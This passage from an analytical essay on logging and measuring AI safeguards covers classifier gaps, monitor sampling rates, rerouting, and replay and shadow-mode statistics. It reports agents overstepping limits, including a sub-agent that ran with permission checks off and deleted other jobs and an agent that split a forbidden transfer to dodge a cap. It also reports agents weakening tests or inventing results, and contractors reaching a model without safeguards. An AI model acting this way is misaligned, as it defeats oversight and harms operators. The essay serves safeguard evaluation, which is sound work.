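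The argument from short conversations is also open to dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi (2026) argues that someone who already has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on one particular problem that a single exchange could solve. On that view, the length of a conversation is a poor measure of how much it helped.

The 1,197 flags do not show how many answers the missing classifiers would have blocked, because Sonnet 5 is a different detector with its own instructions and errors. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million does not give a rate of dangerous requests either, since one transcript can contain many exchanges. Estimating the missed interventions would require running the original classifiers, with their original thresholds, over the same text.

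The review begun in April 2026 was possible only because transcripts had been kept. Rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. That is an increase for customers who had asked for no retention. If the feedback platforms had also kept only 30 days of data, the review could have reached back only to March and would have covered less than a tenth of the period under review.

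Anthropic said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its report supports that concern with another example. According to thezvi's account, Anthropic's filters for keeping certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### What an analyst would have got wrong

An analyst who knew only that Anthropic's models had blocking classifiers would have made different errors depending on the data used. In an invented example, ordinary customers and contractors each send 100 dangerous requests. The classifier stops 90 percent of the requests it checks, but it doesn't check the contractors'.

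| Traffic | Dangerous requests | Flags in the log | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, classifier on | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Contractors, classifier off | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 200 | 90 | 110 |

An analyst who starts from laboratory tests and assumes that the classifier covers everyone would forecast 20 dangerous answers, but the true number is 110. Starting from the answers instead, the analyst would estimate that the classifier prevented 90 of 200, or 45 percent. That is the correct presence effect across covered and uncovered traffic combined. Because it includes traffic the classifier doesn't cover, it would make a classifier that stops nine in ten dangerous requests look like one that misses more than half.

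The flags are the most misleading evidence. Customers have 90 and contractors have none, so the contractors appear never to ask for anything dangerous, and an analyst might recommend supervising them less. When the provider repairs the gap, the contractors' traffic will start producing flags, and a chart of flags over time will seem to show a wave of attacks in the month when protection began.

The risk-weighted use p is zero on the contractors' traffic, so no correction for use can recover the activation effect from that traffic. Separating the two groups would help, but it requires a log that marks the exemption.

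### Agents with no record, and monitors that sample

Rud.is describes a second incident in Anthropic's report, for which no transcripts exist because the company neither logged nor monitored an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs.

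Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being skipped. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such computers. If the agents had done something less conspicuous, they might have left no evidence.

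In a third case, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. A record of how Anthropic had configured Mythos Preview for its intended users would not have shown this unprotected access.

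A monitor that works as designed may still examine only part of the traffic. Anthropic checks its employees' use of its models after the fact, and rud.is lists the rates. One monitor examines 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. For a request in the second group, "monitoring enabled" means there is a 1 in 500 chance that the monitor examined it.

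Unknown coverage makes estimation harder than low coverage does. If Anthropic chose the 0.2 percent at random and found three dangerous actions, the best estimate for that whole group would be 1,500, though an estimate based on only three findings would be very uncertain. An outsider would also need to know what happened to the flags afterwards. Thezvi notes that a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 and, in two cases, also removed most of the true alarms. The roughly 50 cases a week that reach human reviewers are therefore not a reliable measure of the number of problems.

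### A weaker model for suspicious requests

A safeguard can also intervene by changing which model answers. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic but acknowledged that it would sometimes affect legitimate work.

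At first, only people using the newest test version of Codex's command-line program saw a notice when this happened. OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions of Codex within days. Until then, a programmer on another version could receive an answer from GPT-5.2 with no message explaining why it seemed worse than usual. The API request logs showed which model had responded.

The name of the model that answered is useful evidence of an intervention if the log also records which model the user requested. If a user requested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 answered, something rerouted the request. If the log records only the model that answered, a rerouted request looks the same as one from a user who chose GPT-5.2.

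The log entry doesn't show why the rerouting occurred. OpenAI was making many of these decisions for whole accounts, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity through Trusted Access. A request to change the color of a button might therefore have gone to GPT-5.2 because of something the user had asked the day before. OpenAI said it planned to judge most requests individually in the future.

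Rerouting can also make a comparison between the two models misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests for GPT-5.3-Codex come from attackers, and without rerouting the model would give useful help with 20 of them. The classifier reroutes 80 of the 100 to GPT-5.2, which helps with 4. GPT-5.3-Codex answers the other 20 and helps with 4. Rerouting therefore reduces successful attacks from 20 to 8, or by 60 percent.

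When the answers are grouped by the model that produced them, 4 of GPT-5.2's 80 answers are harmful (5 percent), compared with 4 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 9,920 (0.04 percent). GPT-5.2, the weaker model, seems more than 100 times as dangerous because the classifier sent it almost only requests from attackers. Grouping the answers by the model that the user requested avoids this error because it keeps all 10,000 together.

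According to OpenAI's later documentation, users have more control over the switch. With GPT-5.6, they can choose whether to retry with Luna, and OpenAI promises on its help page that this control will not silently change the model. The November API page describes errors and revoked access but not rerouting. It also notes that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a finding about one product may not apply to the other.

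### What outsiders can measure

A researcher without access to a provider's logs can still compare two versions of a service by sending the same prompts to both. For example, a company might offer the same model through its API and in a consumer product with extra safeguards. If 500 dangerous prompts produce 100 harmful answers through the API and 40 in the product, the added safeguards have a presence effect of 60 percent on those prompts.

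The 60 percent applies only to the safeguards that the product adds. The API may have its own classifiers, and the model's training to refuse dangerous requests affects both the product and the API. For the comparison to work, both must also use the same underlying model with similar instructions and tools. Providers often give consumer products hidden instructions, which may change the answers even if no filter activates.

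Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would suit such a test unusually well. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage. A difference in harmful answers would therefore be hard to attribute to the model itself. Few outsiders could carry out the comparison, however, because Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

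Account-level safeguards can become more active during a test, a problem that has no parallel in crash studies. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous prompts looks like an attacker. In Codex, enough of these prompts can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends, and in the API they can lead OpenAI to revoke access. The last 100 prompts may then face a much more active safeguard than the first 100 did, and a more active one than an attacker with a single question would face. Testers can randomize the order of the prompts and report early and late results separately.

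The test also would not reveal the activation effect in real use. If the product answers a dangerous prompt, the tester can't tell whether its classifier missed the danger or never ran. Counting visible notices gives only a minimum number of interventions, since some safeguards may act without showing one. Researchers also write their own prompts, while the presence effect in real use depends on what users ask and which users have exemptions. For example, a test of the public product would not have covered the route used by the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

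### What incident reports ask for

Incident reports could supply some of the information that these tests can't. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the AI system, access to the system and information about the tools that an agent used. For a safeguard, the most useful additions would be its version and threshold, whether it ran on the request, the score, the action that followed and any exemption or override. Reports should record "unknown" separately from "off", as NHTSA's withdrawn field for driving automation did.

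Anthropic's disclosure meets much of this standard. It gives the dates of the gap, the traffic affected, the cause and the method of the later review. It doesn't give the rate at which the classifiers flagged comparable traffic when they were working, so a reader can't estimate how many interventions were lost. If the classifiers normally flagged 20 exchanges per million, for example, they would have flagged about 2,660 of the 133 million exchanges, assuming that contractors asked for the same things as other users. Red-teamers ask for different things, so their traffic would need a separate rate.

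Legal reporting rules require less information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, sets up a form for reporting "critical safety incidents". The form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. It has no field for the state of a safeguard. The classifier gap probably would not have qualified as such an incident anyway, because the law's definition mostly requires actual harm, and Anthropic found none.

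The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to requiring a record of whether a safeguard ran. Companies that sign it agree to analyze the root cause of a serious incident, including any failure or circumvention of their safeguards. That analysis should reveal whether someone had switched off a classifier. But the code requires a prose explanation, not a standard entry for whether each safeguard ran, so reports from different companies would be hard to combine. NHTSA's standing order on driving automation is more specific because it makes reporting depend on whether the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact.

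For now, the public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web found nothing comparable from its rivals. Anthropic's account is also incomplete. The company asked its model Claude to review part of the report, and Claude's published review criticizes the company for fully redacting an incident that Claude rated among the most informative. Because one company reports in detail and others don't, a count of known gaps can't show which company has the most reliable safeguards, and the company that searches hardest for gaps may appear to have the worst safeguards.

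## Recovering and recording activation in AI systems

Unlike a crash investigator, an AI provider can sometimes run a past event through the safeguard again. If the provider has kept the text, it can check that text for harm afterwards, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts. For future requests, it can make the safeguard log its decisions without acting on them, and it can randomly choose which accounts the safeguard protects.

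### Replay and its errors

To estimate harm by replay, a provider keeps the transcripts, runs a detector over them, has people check a random sample, and corrects the flagged share for the detector's errors. The provider needs the original classifier to count lost interventions, but a better detector gives a closer estimate of how much dangerous material the traffic contained.

The correction uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous transcripts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. If a share π of all transcripts is dangerous, the flagged share f is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

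f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

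Suppose a million transcripts include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It flags 90 of the dangerous transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 92 percent of its flags are false alarms. The formula recovers the correct count of 100 from these 1,090 flags only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. An analyst who believed it was 99.95 percent would estimate 656 dangerous transcripts, and one who believed it was 99.89 percent would get a negative number.

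Such precision requires staff to check many transcripts. If they checked 2,000 harmless transcripts and the detector had flagged two of them, the 95 percent interval for the false alarm rate would run from about 0.01 to 0.36 percent. The estimated number of dangerous transcripts could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 1,100.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct estimates of how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. For one film dataset, it estimated specificity from three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

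*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the expected false alarm rate, which was 3.2 percent for its detector. For a rare harm, such a zero would mean only that the detector can't separate the harm from its own false alarms. The paper calculates its intervals by redrawing the data and both error rates 10,000 times, so they include uncertainty about the detector.

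When harm is rare, it's better to have people read the flagged transcripts. Reading all 1,090 would identify the 90 dangerous ones without using the specificity, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity gives an estimated total of 100. The cases the detector missed are harder to count. If staff read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the upper limit on missed cases would still be about 1,000. They would learn more by reading mainly transcripts that scored just below the threshold, as long as they weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They could also plant known dangerous transcripts to measure the sensitivity, though real attackers may be harder to spot.

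No correction works if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality check failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula can only give an estimate of zero or less.

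The cause was partly a missing connection. The check included a language model that graded each conversation, and it noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. But the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. If the log had recorded only "pass" or "fail", the grader would have seemed to miss these problems, and an engineer might have replaced it instead of connecting its notes to the pass decision.

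### What replay can't recover

Replay can't recover deleted transcripts, and a provider that keeps only flagged transcripts can't look for cases its classifier missed. If engineers replaced the old classifier without keeping a copy, replay can show only what the current safeguard would have done.

A detector's error rates may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. It also notes that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60 percent each, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes five points in the estimate.

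Conditions during replay also differ from those at the time of the request. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Meta tests its recommendation software, describes recorded requests that originally finished normally but could trigger a timing fault when replayed. Conversely, a content filter might have timed out during a busy hour but run normally in a replay at night.

Replay therefore shows what a filter would have decided if it had run, but not whether it ran. The provider can often tell whether it ran by comparing the replayed decisions with what users received. Suppose the original filter, replayed over a month of traffic, flags 500 requests that people confirm were dangerous. The live system blocked 300 of them and answered 200. If the filter always returns the same result for the same text and nobody overrode it, then it did not run on those 200 requests.

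The filter's risk-weighted use, p, is then about 60 percent, even if it ran on 95 percent of all requests. If it stops 90 percent of dangerous requests while active, its presence effect is only 54 percent. This calculation requires the provider to keep blocked requests as well as answered ones, and it assumes that the filter misses dangerous requests equally often in both groups.

The old transcripts also can't show what users would have done after a block, because those users got answers. Blocked users might have given up, reworded the question or gone to another company's model. Counting every flagged answer as a prevented harm would therefore overstate the filter's benefit.

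### Shadow mode

A safeguard in shadow mode computes and logs its decision on live requests but does not act on it. Unlike replay, this records how the current version behaves under real load, and the provider can keep the decisions without keeping the text.

Anthropic tested a new classifier system this way on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025, and January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a first detector, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second one that uses more. The whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version in a previous study.

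The company can use these figures to work out how often the system would interrupt people and how much computing it would need. The figures don't measure how much harm it would prevent, because a low flag rate could come from few false alarms or from many missed attacks.

A log of shadow decisions can also mislead a later analyst. An entry such as "Classifier ran, verdict: block" suggests that the answer was blocked, but in shadow mode the user still received it. The log therefore has to record whether the safeguard's verdict was enforced.

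### Comparing like with like

Shadow mode is most useful in an experiment. Suppose a provider randomly assigns half its accounts to a filter that blocks and half to the same filter in shadow mode. The analyst can then compare requests that the filter blocked in the first group with requests that it would have blocked in the second. Recording what the filter would have blocked is called counterfactual logging. Without it, the analyst has to compare all the requests in both groups, including the great majority that the filter would never have blocked.

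In an invented example, each group sends a million requests, and the filter triggers on 1 percent of them. Without blocking, users report a problem after 10 percent of requests, whether or not the filter triggers. Blocking lowers that share to 8 percent among the requests that trigger the filter.

| Comparison | Problems, filter in shadow mode | Problems, filter blocking | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
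|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100,000 | 99,800 | 200 | 424 |
| Triggered requests only | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40 |

The filter prevents 200 problems in both rows. The difference is less than half its standard error in the first row, too small to distinguish from chance, and about five times its standard error in the second. To get the same precision from all requests, the provider would need roughly 100 times as many.

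*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that dropping untriggered cases multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by roughly the trigger rate. Variance falls about 20-fold at a 5 percent trigger rate and 100-fold at 1 percent. The reduction is smaller if harm is concentrated where the filter triggers, as it should be with a good filter. If half of a rare harm came from the triggered 1 percent of requests, dropping the rest would only halve the variance.

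Sometimes only the protected group has a record of triggers, for example because the filter didn't run for the others. Deng and colleagues found a way to recover much of the lost precision. Users who never triggered the feature should do no better or worse than similar users in the comparison group, so any difference between them must be noise. The method weights the comparison group to resemble those users, measures the difference and uses it to remove noise from the main result. In one experiment at Airbnb, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The method can give a biased answer if the weighting fails to make the two groups alike.

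### Ghost ads and silent warnings

Advertisers have the same problem, since most people in a campaign's target group never see the ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) reports that the share who do can be 3 percent or less. The older solution was to show the comparison group a charity ad. But modern advertising systems learn who clicks on what and choose each ad's audience accordingly. An ad for expensive shoes would go to people who like fashion, and a charity ad about sea turtles would go to people who like nature, so the two audiences would differ before either ad had any effect.

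Johnson and colleagues instead had the advertising system run a second, simulated auction for each person in the comparison group. If the shoe ad would have won, the system logs a "ghost ad" and shows the person the ad that would have come next. Analysts then compare people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it. In a test with an online sports retailer, the ads raised sales by 10.8 percent.

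The method needs care when the system doesn't control the last step. For example, a website may refuse an ad that has won the auction, which the simulation can't predict. It would then be biased to compare people in the treatment group who saw the ad with people in the control group who were predicted to see it. Johnson and colleagues instead run the simulation for both groups, compare the outcomes of everyone it selects, and divide the difference by the share of selected people in the treatment group who saw the ad. For a filter that sometimes times out, an analyst should likewise compare requests with the same shadow verdict in both groups, whether or not the live filter finished in time.

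According to *Close Enough?* (2022), Facebook's tool compares everyone who was eligible to see an ad, while Google's compares only people the simulation selects. Facebook's figure is closer to a presence effect and is noisier. Neither system shows whether a person looked at the screen. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) also distinguishes between serving an ad and someone seeing it. Similarly, a lane warning can sound without the driver noticing it.

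Vehicle researchers logged silent warnings before ghost ads existed. Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues (2010), in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report*, lent 16 specially equipped Honda Accords to 108 Michigan drivers for 40 days each. The cars recorded everything but gave no warnings for the first 12 days, then gave warnings for the remaining 28. Lane departures fell 48 percent, from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles.

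Each driver served as their own comparison, so differences between careful and careless people cancel out. This doesn't remove the effect of changes over time, and drivers may have been getting used to an unfamiliar car. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the departure rate dropped by more than half in the third week, when the warnings began. The recordings also showed a possible drawback, with drivers spending 24 percent of their time within one second of the car ahead, up from 21 percent. The trial was too small to measure crashes, so it can't show the net effect of these two changes on safety.

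A companion trial used the same approach with heavy trucks. The trucks drove 140,000 miles with the system silent and 510,000 with it enabled, according to *ITS Research Success Stories*, a government summary.

### Holdouts, rollouts and retries

A randomized holdout is a small, randomly chosen group of accounts for which the safeguard doesn't act. Comparing these accounts with the rest gives a presence effect that doesn't depend on who buys the product or who asks for an exemption. Vehicle researchers can't easily do this, since they don't decide which customers get emergency braking.

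AI providers can't responsibly turn off a safeguard against the most dangerous requests, such as a bioweapons filter, for even 1 percent of users to measure its effect. They could still test a new version in shadow mode while the old one continues to block, or randomize between two kinds of protection, such as an immediate block and a slower second check. Turning a safeguard off for some users (a holdout) is easier to justify when the harms are mild, or when the safeguard's false alarms may do more damage than the problem it addresses.

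If the log contains scores, an analyst can also compare requests just above the blocking threshold with requests just below it. With a threshold of 0.80, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be similar, except that the filter blocks only the second. This comparison doesn't require withholding the safeguard from anyone, but it measures the effect only for borderline requests.

A staged rollout gives the safeguard to everyone eventually, in random order. Accounts that are still waiting serve as the comparison group. This design is easiest to defend when the provider couldn't protect everyone at once anyway.

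Retries complicate all these designs. Suppose 200 people each send one dangerous request, and a filter checks a random half of requests and stops 80 percent of those it checks. Everyone who is blocked tries once more. If the system randomizes again for the second attempt, half of those people get through unfiltered. The table compares the results of counting requests, counting people, and counting people when whole accounts are assigned to the filtered or unfiltered group.

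| Assignment and count | Answered with the filter | Answered without it | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By request, counting requests | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| By request, counting people by their first request | 68% | 100% | 32% |
| By account, counting people | 36% | 100% | 64% |

The last row gives the right answer for a filter that covers everyone, because 36 percent of people would still get through after two attempts. Counting requests ignores successful retries. Randomizing each attempt separately lets a blocked person try again and land in the holdout, which could not happen if the filter covered everyone. Randomizing by account works only if people don't open a second account that happens to be in the holdout.

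*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) lists the conditions for analyzing only triggered cases when users can affect one another. Whether someone triggers must not depend on anyone's assignment, and assignments must not affect people who don't trigger. A block that provokes three more attempts breaks the first condition. Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem with advertising systems that respond to each person's behavior. Only the first ad is strictly comparable between groups, because the system may treat people differently after they react to that ad.

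For filters, the analyst should therefore match accounts on their first would-be block and count everything after it. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this kind of analysis, which keeps users in the comparison after their first trigger, even on days when they don't trigger again.

### Before, during and after partial coverage

When a company introduces safeguards gradually but not at random, it can still analyze the periods of the rollout separately. Nadgowda and colleagues did this in their Meta study of three safeguards that protect live services from test traffic. One sends test traffic to separate machines, another stops a test when the services it uses begin to fail, and the third limits how many machines a test can reach. Although these are not safety filters on AI answers, they present the same problem of partial coverage.

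The study classified 46 percent of its test runs as before the rollout, 8 percent as during partial coverage and 46 percent as after the rollout. Adding the 8 percent to either side would have made the comparison less clear, much as the unassigned miles did in NHTSA's analysis of Autosteer. Faults still occurred in the 81 days after the rollout, but the measured burden on Meta's resources from the targeted kinds of fault fell to zero.

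Nadgowda and colleagues say this comparison is "not a causal estimate" that the safeguards reduced the underlying fault rate. It also can't show which of the three safeguards mattered, or whether engineers fixed other things in the meantime. The paper gives the burden only relative to the earlier period and leaves out incidents with no recorded value, so a reader can't tell how many incidents the drop is based on. With only three incidents, all of them would fall in the first of two equal periods one time in eight by chance.

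The study has stronger evidence about what the safeguards did. In a separate three-month period, the monitors canceled about 5 percent of the tests on one service. But a single disturbance could stop several tests, so there may have been fewer distinct faults than cancellations. Repeated crashes also inflate totals. In one set of data, bursts of crashes on the same machine made up 39 percent of crashes but only 11 percent of separate episodes. A log of blocked AI requests would have the same flaw if it counted one person's 50 retries as 50 attacks.

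### What outcome-only logs would have hidden

Two experiments with AI agents recorded more than the final result. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested 15 written rules for a coding agent, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. The rules are instructions and can't block an action. The agent loads only the rules that seem relevant to its current task, so a rule can be in the set without being active.

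Dai and Wang ran each of 100 programming tasks three times with the rules and three times without them, using Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behavior. The agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding its instructions or inventing a result, in 207 of 300 runs without the rules and 80 of 300 runs with them, a presence effect of 61 percent.

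Three reviewers then judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 guarded runs. They found a safety gain in 129 runs, no attributable effect in 139 and an adverse effect in 32. In seven of the adverse cases, the rules led the agent to take an abnormal action. In the other 25, the only adverse effect was that the agent left legitimate work undone, which also happened in 29 of the runs with a safety gain.

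A log of completed tasks would have shown successes rising from 65 to 105, but it would have omitted most of the fall in abnormal behavior and the 55 runs in which the rules prevented some of the user's legitimate work. Engineers would need that information to decide whether to strengthen the rules or relax them.

The labels for individual runs are less certain than the totals. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, and some of the 129 gains may be luck because the agent sometimes behaves well without them. Dai and Wang grouped the results by the type of rule the agent loaded. Rules about running commands and recovering from errors were active most often and had the most beneficial effects, 120 in all. But the unguarded runs have no record of which rules the agent would have loaded. With such a record, Dai and Wang could have estimated a rule's activation effect by comparing runs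 where it was relevant.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) distinguished attempted violations from completed ones. They gave two models control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one setting the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, the paper reports that Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 percent of runs with blocking and completed one in 41 percent of runs without it.

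These are separate runs, and the 41 percent comes from the setting without blocking, so the gap doesn't mean that blocking stopped half of the attempts, though the paper interprets it roughly that way. A simpler explanation may be that the paper pooled the two settings. It describes 50 runs for each model, type of task and setting, but reports both figures out of 100. If 41 of 50 runs attempted a violation in each setting, the pooled attempt rate would be 82 percent. Only the 41 runs without blocking could complete one, which would be 41 percent of the 100. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation.

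The experiment still shows why a log should include attempted transfers. With blocking on, a log of only completed transfers would contain no violations, so the model would appear to obey the limit, and an operator might remove the block as unnecessary. Such a log can also mislead when blocking is off. In one run without it, the agent split a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000, each of which would look permissible on its own.

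Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give a similar example from coding. One agent fails because of a small syntax error and another because it deletes an entire branch of the code, but a test that records only pass or fail gives both the same result. They recommend keeping the agent's instructions, each step it took, the final result, and the grader's input and decision.

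### A minimal set of log fields

No published study appears to apply the vehicle corrections, such as division by use or the screening method, to logs from a deployed AI system. Missing records are probably part of the reason, since both methods require some measure of how often the safeguard was running. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue more broadly that AI developers underuse causal methods. In one of their examples, a larger model looks worse in the logs because it receives the harder questions, which is the same bias as in the rerouting to GPT-5.2.

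The fields below would supply it. The log needs an entry for every request, including those that the safeguard skipped or passed.

| Field | What to record | Estimate it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Coded account, session and request | Effect per person, with retries counted together |
| Configuration | Safeguard, version, threshold and exemptions | Presence effect, and replay with the right classifier |
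| Run status | Completed, timed out, skipped, off or unknown | Rate of use and, with reviewed outcomes, the activation effect |
| Mode | Acting or shadow | Comparison of real blocks with would-be blocks |
| Score | The number, as well as the verdict | Interventions at other thresholds, and the effect near the threshold |
| Action | Block, warning or reroute, with any override | Rates of intervention and of bypass after an intervention |
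| Assignment | Experimental group and the chance of being in it | Presence effect free of confounding |
| Reviewed outcome | Human judgment of a random sample, with the chance of selection | Detector errors, the amount of harm and risk-weighted use |

The last field matters most for the vehicle corrections. Run status alone gives the share of requests that a filter checked. To find p, reviewers have to judge requests from both checked and unchecked traffic, and for blocked requests they have to judge what the model would have answered. When harm is rare, they should read more of the high-scoring requests and use the recorded chance of selection to weight the results. If the filter didn't run on the unchecked traffic, replaying it through the filter can supply the missing scores.

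Some customers don't allow a provider to keep their text. The provider can still store every field except the reviewed outcome, since the other fields contain no part of the conversation. An analyst could then calculate how often the safeguard ran and intervened for those customers, but would have to use error rates measured on customers whose transcripts people can read.
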